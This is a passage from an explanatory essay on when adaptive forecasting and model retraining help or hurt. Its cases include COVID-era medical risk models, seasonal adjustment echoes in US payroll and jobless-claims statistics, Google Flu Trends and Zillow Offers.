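K × (actual value − forecast), where K = P/(P + R)

P measures the uncertainty of the current estimate and R the noise in a single observation. When R is 1, the filter makes 80% of the correction immediately if P is 4 and 20% if P is 0.25. Unlike exponential smoothing with a fixed step, the filter can therefore make a larger share of the correction when its estimate is more uncertain.

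They also use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, and they transfer what they learned from Italy's lockdown to France. Italy locked down first, so its data could help predict changes in French demand before they appeared in French data.

Adapting helped here partly because feedback was quick and the change lasted much longer than the interval between observations. The lockdown lasted 55 days, from 17 March to 11 May 2020, and demand figures normally arrive within a day or so. By the same calculation as for the bus strike, ignoring a shock of that length produces about 14 times as much squared error as following it with a = 0.3. The shock was short for the economic model because the same spring amounts to two or three monthly observations, and the first extreme one arrived in May.

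The frozen models also differed in their inputs. A VAR's forecasts respond to a collapse even with fixed parameters, because its inputs include last month's values. An electricity model whose inputs are the calendar and the weather can't reflect a fall in demand until someone updates it, so the electricity models had much more to gain from new parameters.

The French comparison covers demand during the lockdown, when adaptation should look best. Adjusting to a shock makes a forecast less accurate after the shock ends, as the bus example showed. If demand recovered gradually as the restrictions eased, this loss of accuracy was probably small.

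### Recent medical records or all of them

Anyone retraining a medical model has to decide how much old data to keep. Zhou and colleagues replayed eight prediction tasks to compare training on a sliding window with training on all past data. The tasks included survival from three cancers, deaths from COVID-19 and findings on chest X-rays. At each point in time, they trained one model on the latest four years of data (four months for COVID-19) and another on all data up to then. They tested both models on all later periods without updating them.

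AUROC measures how well each model ranked patients by risk. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not.

| Task | Recent data only, compared with all past data |
|---|---|
| Breast and lung cancer survival | Similar at first, clearly worse when the model was 8 to 22 years old |
| Colon cancer survival | About the same |
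| Deaths in intensive care, deaths on the liver transplant list, chest X-rays | Similar or slightly better when new, then worse |
| COVID-19 deaths, south-western Pennsylvania | Worse |
| COVID-19 deaths, whole United States | Better throughout |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that, as models age, training on all past data is more reliable than training on a recent window in seven of the eight tasks, although the difference was small for colon cancer. To find out why, they also trained models on a random sample of all past data, the same size as the recent window. In four of the tasks the sample did no better than the window, so the window's main problem there was that it contained fewer patients, not that they were recent.

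Lung cancer shows a different problem, in which a training window can discard the only examples of a situation that later returns. In 1988 the cancer registry introduced a new set of fields describing how far a tumour had spread, and it removed them in 2003. A model trained on four years from the 1990s had seen these fields for every patient and relied on them, so its accuracy fell sharply when they disappeared. A model trained on all years had also learned from patients recorded before 1988 and avoided the drop. The change was partly in which data were missing rather than in the disease.

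The exception was the national COVID-19 data, where conditions favored a short window. It had 941,140 patients and few features. A smaller sample was already enough to train the model well, so the older records added little, and the disease and its treatment were changing quickly.

More complex models could also lose their advantage as they aged. For lung cancer, a neural network at first ranked patients better than logistic regression, a much simpler method, but fell behind after about four years. A test on shuffled data shows the neural network's initial lead but not that it later fell behind.

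These results apply less to an operator who retrains every year, because that operator mostly uses fresh models. On fresh data, training on the window worked at least as well as training on all past data in several tasks. The cancer replays also seem to give the models information from the future. A model dated 2003 learns from patients diagnosed that year, but nobody could have known their five-year survival until 2008. A real model would have lacked the latest five years of outcomes, and a four-year window would have been out of date from the start.

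### Updating a COVID-19 risk model

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment*, compared updating directly with leaving a model alone. They used the records of one million adults in the UK to predict who would catch COVID-19 and die of it within 70 days. They trained the original model on the first wave, from January to April 2020, and then updated copies of it about every three months in three ways:

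- Recalibration keeps the model's weights for age, illness and other factors, and rescales the overall level of risk to match the latest period.
- Refitting discards the old model and estimates a new one from the latest period alone.
- Bayesian updating starts from the previous estimates and moves them towards the new data.

They tested each updated model on the following period. The table shows actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, calculated from the calibration scores they report. A value of 1 is ideal, and a value above 1 means more people died than the model predicted.

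| Test period | Never updated | Recalibrated | Refitted | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 1.75 | 23.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| February to April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first test, every kind of updating helped. The original model, built on data from the first wave, predicted about eight times as many deaths in the quieter months as actually occurred.

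Recalibration had scaled everyone's predicted risk down to match the quiet period from August to October, just before the second wave. The data were accurate and the method worked as intended, but about 24 times as many people died that winter as the recalibrated model predicted. The original model was wrong by a factor of only 1.75.

Refitting and Bayesian updating used data from the same quiet months, but their predictions for the winter were almost exactly right. They also used the recent number of cases in each region, an input that recalibration cannot add to a model. Cases were already rising by the start of November, so this input probably explains why they did better than recalibration. If so, their success came from measuring the cause of the change as well as from updating.

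In the last period, all three kinds of updating did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The updates had just used data from the winter wave, but vaccination, which was not among the inputs, was reducing deaths. The refitted and Bayesian models predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred.

In the table's nine comparisons, updating moved the total closer to the truth five times and further away four times. Luck also seems to have helped the original model, because the level of risk it learned in the first wave lay between those of the quiet summer and the winter peak.

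Updating did less well at ranking patients by risk. Recalibration cannot change the ranking, but refitting and Bayesian updating can. In six comparisons, they improved it once, equalled it once and made it worse four times. Most of these differences were small. The largest came from the first Bayesian update, which cut the ranking score from 0.92 to 0.76. Tanner and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to a mismatch between the assumptions of the original and updated models, so it was the result of a technical mistake and is weak evidence about updating in general.

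Updating looked better in their simulations, where change was steadier. In one, the yearly rate of events fell from 5% to 2% over five quarters, and recalibrating every quarter kept the predictions much closer to the truth than not updating. The pandemic came in waves that reversed about as quickly as the updates arrived.

### How often a newer model would help

The pandemic was exceptional, and in calmer years updating a model may make little difference. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, tested this on 1,010 tasks. Each task was to predict one of 242 diagnoses, laboratory results or procedures in a particular year between 2015 and 2020. They trained one model on data from the previous year and another on the current year's, then tested both on other records from the current year.

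The current-year model was clearly better in only 98 tasks (9.7%), and 62 of those were in 2020. This is a generous estimate of the benefit of yearly retraining, because nobody could have had the current-year model at the start of the year. The remaining tasks showed no clear gain for patients as a whole. The study tested only for improvements, so the result doesn't show how often a newer model would have been worse.

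Gains for particular patients may also not show up in overall averages. In 93.0% of the tasks, Ji and colleagues found some group for whom the newer model was better. They searched for patients on whom the older model made larger errors, then checked the result on separate data.

Their results also show that a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to whether retraining will help. They compared their test with the more common one, which checks whether last year's model has become less accurate. The common test flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them a new model was not clearly better. It also missed 61 of the 98 tasks in which the new model was clearly better. For instance, when colonoscopies became rarer in 2020, the 2019 model's score went up, but a model trained on 2020 data scored even higher.

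In other replays, retraining clearly helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replays emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 to predict which patients the hospital would admit. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 data and never updated had an average AUROC of 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. The frozen model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022.

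*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar result for children. A model retrained weekly had a mean squared error of 0.113 on its predicted probabilities, compared with 0.123 for one that was never retrained. The probabilities from the model that was never retrained were also further from the actual admission rates.

Quick feedback probably helps to explain these results. A hospital knows within hours or days whether it admitted a patient. In the four deployed systems that *Validation is not enough* examines, outcomes in acute care were similarly quick, but those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks. Such delays make retraining riskier, as with the bus counts.

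### When predictions change the outcomes

Replays leave out one important way retraining can do harm. Doctors who see that a model rates a patient as high-risk may prevent the predicted outcome, and the model then learns from records that its own predictions have altered. This is an example of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences what it predicts. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the problem for SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland. While the fourth version of the score was in development, general practitioners could already see the third and might have acted on it.

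Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of emergency admission, which extra care cuts to 20%. Doctors give this care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. One clinic keeps its original model, and another retrains its model every year on only the previous year's outcomes.

| Year | Retrained model predicts | Extra care? | Admissions with retrained model | Admissions with frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
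| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 | 200 |

Because of the extra care, 200 patients go to hospital in the first year instead of 400. The retrained model then estimates these patients' risk at 20%, so they lose the care that kept it low. Over four years, the clinic that retrains has 1,200 emergency admissions, compared with 800 at the clinic that doesn't.

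Comparing predictions with outcomes would not show which clinic is doing better, because both models are wrong by 20 percentage points every year. The retrained model predicts 40% when the actual rate is 20%, and 20% when it is 40%. The frozen model keeps predicting 40% for patients whose rate with care is 20%. After the first year, the frozen model's errors would look like a good reason to retrain it.

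A replay cannot measure this effect, because the outcomes in old records stay the same whatever the tested model predicts. Recording who received extra care can help, since a model can then estimate the risk with and without that care. But if every high-risk patient gets the care, the records contain no comparable patients who went without it, and the model has to rely on data from before the programme began.

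## Seasonal adjustment of employment statistics after 2008 and 2020

US payrolls shrank by 2.6 to 3.1 million jobs every January from 2011 to 2019, according to raw counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The challenges of seasonal adjustment for the Current Employment Statistics survey*. Much of the drop was routine, because shops let their Christmas staff go and cold weather slows building work. The Bureau estimates the usual change for each calendar month and removes it to make recessions and recoveries visible. It updates this estimate as new counts arrive, so the official jobs figure comes from an adaptive algorithm.

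A recession can distort the estimate of the normal seasonal pattern. If a financial crisis destroys jobs over one winter, the algorithm may treat part of the loss as normal for winter and then show false gains in the winters that follow. Economists call these *seasonal echoes*. This is the same kind of error as when a straight line fitted to data with a one-day bus strike showed growth.

### How the filter learns the seasons

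Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, describes X-12, the program that US agencies used at the time. In outline, it works like this:

1. Average the counts over about a year, centred on each month. The seasons cancel out, which leaves a rough trend.
2. Subtract the trend from the counts, leaving the seasonal movement and noise.
3. For each calendar month, average what is left over several neighbouring years. This gives the seasonal pattern.
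4. Shift the twelve monthly values so that they cancel over a year, and subtract them from the counts.
5. Estimate a better trend from the adjusted figures and repeat the process.

The average in step 3 determines how fast the estimated seasonal pattern can change. Most payroll series use a "3×5" filter, a three-year average of five-year averages. In the middle of a long record, it covers seven years, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The latest month has no later years to average, so the program extends the record with up to two years of forecasts and gives more weight to the most recent counts.

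Suppose employment normally stays level in November, but a crisis cuts 600,000 jobs that month. A simple filter that averages the latest three Novembers puts the normal change at −200,000. It subtracts this from the actual change and reports a loss of only 400,000. In each of the next two Novembers employment is level, but the filter reports a gain of 200,000 because the crisis is still in the average. A seasonal pattern fixed before the crisis would have given the right figure in all three years.

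Step 4 spreads the error to other months. Because the twelve values must sum to zero, the false November gain shrinks to about 183,000, and each of the other eleven months shows a false loss of about 17,000. Such an echo moves jobs between months but leaves the year's total unchanged.

The frozen pattern does worse when the seasons really change. If delivery firms start hiring 30,000 extra people every December, the three-year filter counts 20,000 of them as unusual in the first year, 10,000 in the second and none after that. The frozen pattern counts all 30,000 as unusual every year. Wright found a real example in courier firms. Their adjusted employment still jumped each December and fell back in the New Year, because online shopping had changed the seasonal pattern faster than the official filter adapted.

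### The echo of the 2008 recession

The worst job losses of the 2008 recession came between November 2008 and March 2009. X-12 automatically gives less weight to a single extreme month, but Wright argues that this doesn't protect it from a slump lasting several months.

To measure the distortion, he reproduced the official procedure for the 152 industry series that make up total payrolls. He then altered the counts from July 2008 to May 2009 so that adjusted employment fell steadily, by about 550,000 jobs a month, and ran the procedure again. The difference between the two runs shows how the timing of the losses affected later figures.

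At first, the recession pushed adjusted payrolls up in the first half of the year and down in the second, by slightly more than 100,000 each. The error recurred every year but shrank, and it was quite small by 2013. A swing of about 200,000 over six months raises or lowers measured job growth by roughly 33,000 a month, enough to make growth look stronger in early spring and weaker in summer.

In a second test, Wright treated all the counts for 2008 and 2009 as missing, so the program filled them in from earlier data. This is close to comparing the adaptive filter with a copy that did not use data from the recession. The distortion had the same shape as before and was again about 100,000 in 2010.

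This is strong evidence that an adaptive method can turn accurate data into misleading figures. The payroll counts are survey estimates with sampling error, but miscounting did not create the echo. The program is public, and Wright's version differed from the published totals by only 10,000 jobs on average, so he could change the recession months, keep the rest of the procedure the same, and measure the result.

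To show how an echo fades, he also added 1% to employment in January to March 2007. Adjusted employment rose by only about 0.8%, because the filter treated the rest as seasonal. The following January, adjusted employment was about 0.15% too low, and after three years the effect had mostly gone. Figures for earlier years changed too, because the filter averages data from both before and after each date.

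It is less clear whether the 2008 echo misled anyone. Early in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the Federal Reserve began preparing to withdraw its emergency support for the economy, but resumed it when growth faltered. Wright suggests the seasonal error may have contributed. He also found that payroll figures tended to beat forecasts when the echo inflated the figures, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

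### Would a slower filter have done better?

Wright recommends letting the seasonal pattern change more slowly. One option is the 3×9 filter, which spreads its weight over eleven years in the middle of a record and about six at the end. When Wright applied it to payrolls without special treatment of the recession, it lowered the adjusted figures by about 50,000 at the start of 2010 and 2011, and raised them by about as much at the end of 2009 and 2010. The echo is smaller with this filter, but it lasts longer.

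A smaller echo doesn't prove that a filter is better overall, so Wright also tested how well each one helped forecast employment. He made forecasts from the adjusted data, added the seasonal pattern back and compared the results with the unadjusted counts. The table shows the typical forecast error for total employment growth between 2000 and 2013, approximately in per cent.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
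|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.24 | 1.29 | 2.42 |
| Default filters | 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| 3×9 filter | 0.13 | 0.74 | 1.70 |
| Equal weight on all available years | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.66 |
| Fixed monthly terms in the forecasting model | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.82 |

Slower filters forecast somewhat better, especially at longer horizons. The 3×9 filter beat the default by a statistically significant margin at all three horizons, but reduced the error by only 2% at twelve months. The choice of filter matters much less than whether the data is adjusted at all. The last row shows that a fixed pattern can do worse than the default, depending on how a forecaster builds it into the model.

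In a comment on the paper, the economist James Stock found further support for slower filters. In his tests, 48% of the 152 payroll series showed signs of changing seasonal patterns. But the typical drift over ten years was about a quarter as large as the ordinary monthly variation in the rest of the series, so the default filters may be adapting mostly to noise.

Richard Tiller and Thomas Nardone of the Bureau of Labor Statistics were less convinced that the recession had distorted the seasonal adjustments much. They noted that earlier Bureau studies, which used methods that allow for lasting changes in the level of a series, had found no serious distortion. Wright replies that one of those studies, on payrolls, allowed for gradual changes between about October 2007 and May 2010, which would not remove the effect of a few very bad winter months. Tiller and Nardone also said that longer filters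 did little to reduce Wright's estimate of the distortion. His own figures suggest a larger reduction, perhaps by half at the peak, but the two tests are not directly comparable.

Their more basic objection is that nobody observes the true seasonal pattern. Any adjusted figure is an estimate, so Wright can show how far the recession moved the official figures but not exactly how far they were from the truth. He assumes that the sudden losses of 2008–09 were not seasonal, which is plausible for a financial crisis. But the seasonal pattern may also have changed later for other reasons. If firms hired less in early summer and fired less in winter, as some research suggests, the official figures would also look too strong in winter and too weak in summer. In one of Wright's models, the standard error of the seasonal part of a monthly change is about 70,000 jobs, roughly twice the recession's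 average monthly echo in the official figures.

The two sides agreed more about what an agency should do. The Federal Reserve removed the recession's effect from its industrial production figures in 2010, but the Bureau did not do the same for payrolls. Tiller and Nardone worried that manual corrections would make the figures less transparent, and Wright accepted that limiting such corrections could protect the Bureau from accusations of political bias. He recommended that expert users make their own corrections, which would have been possible from late 2009 but not during the worst of the crisis.

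### Manual repairs in 2020

Job losses in the pandemic were so large that the Bureau had to change how it ran the seasonal filter. Seasonally adjusted payrolls fell by more than 20 million in April 2020. Without special treatment, the program would have counted part of that drop as normal for spring, then shown large false gains the following year.

The Bureau marked many observations as outliers, so the program ignores them when it estimates seasonal patterns, though they still appear in the published employment figures. In *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, David Lucca and Jonathan Wright calculate that industries treated this way accounted for about 90% of employment in April 2020 and still accounted for most of it in February 2021.

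The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts some series, such as consumer prices, with seasonal factors it estimates once a year in advance. Its factors for employment series also use the latest month's data. Marking recent months as outliers makes the employment method behave more like the annual one, according to the Bureau's *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. By doing this, the Bureau in effect partly stopped its algorithm from adapting to new data. Forecasters did something similar when they excluded pandemic months from their models.

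From 2011 to 2019, employment normally rose by about 500,000 to 600,000 jobs in March for seasonal reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its first estimate of this seasonal rise for March 2020 was only 360,000 because the pandemic had affected the calculation. The usual annual review would then have spread part of this shortfall over the previous five years. To prevent that, the Bureau used only pre-pandemic data to adjust the earlier years, and the full record to adjust the months from March 2020.

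Someone also has to decide when to stop manual treatment, because an agency that keeps ignoring recent data takes longer to pick up new seasonal patterns. *COVID-19 and NYC Employment Data*, from New York City's budget office (NYC OMB), says this decision ultimately depends on individual judgement. The office had reason to intervene, because earlier estimates had shown the city gaining roughly 229,000 jobs through May, largely because the algorithm was smoothing the 2020 collapse.

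### When a fixed pattern failed

Weekly claims for unemployment benefits had a different problem. The Bureau had fixed their seasonal factors before the pandemic and used *multiplicative* adjustment, which assumes that seasonal swings grow in proportion to the number of claims. An *additive* adjustment assumes that the swings stay the same size:

multiplicative: adjusted claims = actual claims / seasonal factor

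additive: adjusted claims = actual claims − seasonal effect

Suppose 180,000 people file for unemployment benefits in a quiet week of late summer, when the underlying level is 218,000. The multiplicative factor is about 0.83 and the additive effect is −38,000. If 830,000 people file in the same week during a pandemic, the multiplicative method gives an adjusted figure of about 1,005,000 and the additive method gives 868,000. The multiplicative method widens the seasonal gap from 38,000 to 175,000, which ordinary summers give no reason to expect.

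The official figures followed much the same pattern. In three weeks of August 2020, adjusted claims were on average 21% higher than actual claims, according to Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data*. The gap had been 21.5% a year earlier, but there were only about a tenth as many claims then, so it represented far fewer people.

The Department of Labor switched to additive factors in September. Its first release with the new method, *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), reported that claims had fallen by 130,000, to 881,000, but the drop came from comparing an additive figure with the previous week's multiplicative one. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* found that unadjusted claims had risen, as had adjusted claims when both weeks were adjusted by the same method.

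On balance, this case supports adaptation. The seasonal factors came from data before the pandemic, so pandemic data had not distorted them. They failed because a proportional rule that worked at ordinary employment levels no longer fitted, and setting the factors in advance delayed the correction.

### Did the echoes return in 2021?

In March 2021, Lucca and Wright predicted in Liberty Street Economics that the pandemic would still distort seasonally adjusted payrolls despite the Bureau's repairs. They repeated the official adjustment but treated every month from March 2020 onward as an outlier, so the pandemic could not affect the seasonal pattern. Comparing the two versions, they forecast that the official figures would overstate job growth by about 90,000 a month in March and April, continue to overstate it until late summer, and then understate it.

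The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the 2021 figures in February 2022, using new seasonal models. The table shows monthly job growth in thousands, from *The Employment Situation* (2022).

| Month in 2021 | Before revision | After revision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 785 | 704 | −81 |
| April | 269 | 263 | −6 |
| May | 614 | 447 | −167 |
| June | 962 | 557 | −405 |
| July | 1,091 | 689 | −402 |
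| August | 483 | 517 | +34 |
| September | 379 | 424 | +45 |
| October | 648 | 677 | +29 |
| November | 249 | 647 | +398 |
| December | 199 | 510 | +311 |

The direction of the revisions to job growth matches the forecast well. The earlier figures had overstated growth from March to July and understated it from August. But the revisions were much larger than expected, and cut growth from March to July by more than a million jobs. The forecast was also less successful for the level of employment. The spring figures were expected to be too high, but the Bureau raised its figures for March to May and lowered those for June to November.

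Part of the revision came from fuller payroll records, which the Bureau used to replace its survey-based estimates. But the unadjusted total for March changed by only 7,000, so the new seasonal models explain nearly all of that month's 374,000 upward revision to adjusted employment. Those models may also have been imperfect, so the table shows how much the official estimate changed, not its exact error.

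The revision altered the apparent course of the recovery. Job growth had seemed to slow sharply in November and December, but the revised figures showed a combined gain of 1,157,000 jobs for those two months. CEPR (2022), a Washington think tank, said the figures gave "a radically different view of the economy in 2021". Growth over the whole year changed by only 217,000 jobs because most of the monthly errors cancelled out. The unemployment rate, which comes from a separate survey, needed only slight changes in three months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology* (2022).

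### What the agencies changed

The new payroll models could represent changes that lasted longer than a month, as well as isolated bad months. In bars, where employment collapsed and then gradually recovered, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treated April 2020 as a temporary change. In nursing homes, where employment stayed low, it treated the same month as a permanent fall. The Bureau reported in *What's Going on with the Large Revisions in Seasonally Adjusted Employment Estimates?* (2022) that adding these effects to the models stabilised the seasonal pattern. The additions improved the fit for 68% of the series that count all employees, but not for most series on pay or hours.

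The seasonal adjustment of jobless claims took longer to settle. In April 2023 the Department of Labor introduced new seasonal factors, which raised one recent week's figure by 48,000, to 246,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Beat Estimates After Updated Seasonal Factors*. Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed* (2023) says new factors were needed because of the spike of 2020, when claims exceeded six million in a single week. That spike came in spring, so an echo of it would make later spring figures too low, which is consistent with the upward revision. But the Bureau changed several parts of the method at once, so it is unclear how much of the 48,000 was due to an echo.

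By then the Bureau had returned to multiplicative factors for ordinary periods and kept additive ones for the worst of the pandemic. In 2024 it adopted a new model for unemployment claims that estimates the trend, seasonal effects, holiday effects and outliers together. Evans and Doherty, in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data*, explain that the model treats the pandemic as a set of temporary disturbances because treating it as a permanent change could distort the estimates for later years.

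The documented changes to payroll adjustment concern outliers and include no general move to the slower filters that Wright recommended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes using ten years of data, so under that rule 2020 is still part of the calculation in 2026. Its direct effect on the latest figures should be small by now because the usual 3×5 filter extends back only three years, a short span that also made the first echoes so large.

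## Deployed systems: Google Flu Trends, Zillow Offers and a hospital sepsis alert

Wright could rerun the payroll program on altered data because the program is public. Most deployed systems are private, so when one fails, outsiders have only partial records for judging whether its data were accurate, whether it was adapting, how a baseline would have done, and whether a change in the world best explains the failure. None of the three cases here is clear on all four points, but each provides some of the evidence.

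### How Google turned searches into flu estimates

Every week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes, with a delay, the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the current week's share from Google searches.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, describe how Google built Google Flu Trends. The engineers selected 45 search terms from 50 million and combined them in a linear model, which they fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. But a constant bias doesn't lower correlation. For example, predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each prediction is 10 too low.

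The search for good terms also risked overfitting. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the engineers were matching 50 million terms to only 1,152 data points. If one unrelated term in a million happened to follow those points closely, there would be 50 such terms, more than the model used. The engineers did find terms about high school basketball, which is played in winter, and removed them by hand.

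In 2009 a new strain, swine flu, spread outside the usual flu season. Google Flu Trends underestimated flu levels that summer, and Google then revised the model for the first time, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector".

### Three revisions

The 2009 revision raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version ran for about four years and erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high for the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figures.

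Google revised the model again in 2013, after its engineers asked whether it was too simple, and in 2014. It closed the service in 2015. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, Google never disclosed the search terms or the exact number of variables in any revision, so it is hard to say what the later revisions changed.

The Flu Trends model seems to have stayed fixed between revisions, and its first two versions became less accurate the longer they ran. The case is therefore mainly evidence about models that engineers occasionally refine, and only weak evidence about algorithms that keep updating themselves.

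### Comparing Flu Trends with last week's figure

The CDC's own figures provide an obvious baseline. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a rule that predicts this week's share of flu visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. They tested it on every week with a Flu Trends estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. Lazer and colleagues used a slightly more complex baseline, a regression on earlier CDC figures and the time of year. The table gives the average size of the errors in percentage points.

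| Method | Lazer and colleagues | Katsikopoulos and colleagues, final CDC figures | Katsikopoulos and colleagues, first-release CDC figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Latest CDC figure, repeated | – | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on earlier CDC figures | 0.311 | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Flu Trends combined with CDC figures | 0.232 | – | – |

The columns cover different weeks, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Flu Trends did worst in all three.

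The last column is the most realistic because it uses the figures the CDC first published, before later revisions, and a forecaster at the time would have had only those. The error of Flu Trends was 90% larger than the simple rule's with final figures and about 56% larger with first-release figures, although the second test also leaves out some weeks, mostly in summer, for which no first release is available.

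The simple rule is the most adaptive method in the table, so its success doesn't show that it is better not to adapt. The rule is exponential smoothing with a = 1, which uses only the newest observation, so it needed just one new figure to respond when swine flu arrived.

Castle makes a similar objection in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. She agrees that forecasters should routinely test complex models against simple rules, but argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues conflate simplicity with adaptability. One of their own results supports her. When they predicted each week from the same week a year earlier, a rule just as simple but much slower to respond, the average error was 0.73, nearly twice that of Flu Trends. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) defend rules based on human psychology and propose another, the trend-recency heuristic.

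There is no sign that the 2009 revision improved Flu Trends, whose average error was still 0.38 when the weeks before the revision are left out. The simple rule's error also hardly changed, from 0.20 to 0.19, which suggests that the later years weren't much harder to predict. But this compares different years. Isolating the effect of the revision would require running the 45-term version and its successor on the same weeks.

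### What the search data could still contribute

The last row of the table shows that the searches still contained useful information. Adding Flu Trends to the CDC figures cut the error by about a quarter, from 0.311 to 0.232. Lazer and colleagues report that all the differences in their comparison are statistically significant.

The combination also used the recent errors of Flu Trends, which were predictable because an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. If each error is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random part, subtracting the predictable part leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance, so the typical error shrinks by 40%. In practice this means checking the estimates against each new CDC figure and correcting them.

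Lazer and colleagues think regular corrections of this kind would have prevented most of the trouble. If so, Flu Trends needed more adaptation, and Google already had the accurate, slightly late data to do it.

### Why the estimates were too high

The most common explanation in 2013 was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but it can't easily explain more than two years of overestimates. The model had also worked during earlier scares.

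They put more blame on Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Suppose flu-related searches are normally proportional to flu visits, and these features increase those searches by 50%. If 2% of doctor visits are for flu, the estimate will be 3%, even though every search is real and Google has counted them all correctly.

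The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began two months after the first change. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. But the evidence is circumstantial. The model's search terms were secret, so Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones with a public tool that covered only national data. Google's search blog also listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would come soon after some change.

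Overfitting probably explains part of the weakness too. A 2010 study, which predates both of these changes to the search engine, had already found Flu Trends little better than a simple projection from CDC data that were typically two weeks old. The changes therefore cannot be the only reason Flu Trends trailed simple methods, but they better explain why nearly all its errors after August 2011 went in one direction.

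Flu Trends therefore shows that, after people's behaviour changes, accurate data can mislead an elaborate model into doing worse than a one-line rule. It doesn't show that updating the model caused the worse predictions.

### How Zillow priced houses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses through Zillow Offers in 2018. It made owners cash offers, did light repairs and tried to resell the houses quickly at a profit. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that at first local estate agents estimated each price, Zillow compared the estimate with its algorithm's figure, and a team in Seattle then vetted the offer. Zillow later reduced these human checks to make offers faster. The court order *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022) summarises shareholders' claims that in February 2021 Zillow began using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as an initial offer in some markets without involving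 a pricing expert.

The Zestimate had a median error of 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. A buyer of many houses can tolerate such errors if they are independent, because they mostly cancel out. With 10,000 houses and a typical error of 10% on each, the typical error of the average is 10%/√10,000, or 0.1%. But an error in forecasting the whole market affects every house in the same direction, so buying more houses does not reduce it.

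Zillow's plan depended on such forecasts. On an earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had needed to predict prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. It made 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021, but by November it expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter, before interest.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow (2021) then wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses, mostly on homes it had not finished buying, and announced it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

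### Zillow's explanation

Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the company's error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman (2021). Finance chief Allen Parker said on the call that the forecasts had not kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. He said prices were still rising in the second half, but much more slowly.

A forecast that extrapolates recent growth would fail in this way. Suppose a $400,000 house has been gaining 2% a month. At that rate, it would sell for about $433,000 in four months, but if growth slowed to 0.5% a month, it would sell for about $408,000. A company that based its offer on the first figure would overestimate the resale price by about $25,000, even though the house gained value. Zillow has not published its forecasting method, so this example only illustrates how such an error could arise.

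The company buys few houses when its offers are too low, because owners turn them down, but many owners accept when its offers are too high. Suppose it makes 6% per home on 4,000 homes in one quarter and loses 6% per home on 10,000 in the next. The errors are equal and opposite, but the company loses an average of about 2.6% per home over the two quarters. A cautious forecast that never changed would have missed many profitable purchases during the boom but led to fewer bad ones afterwards.

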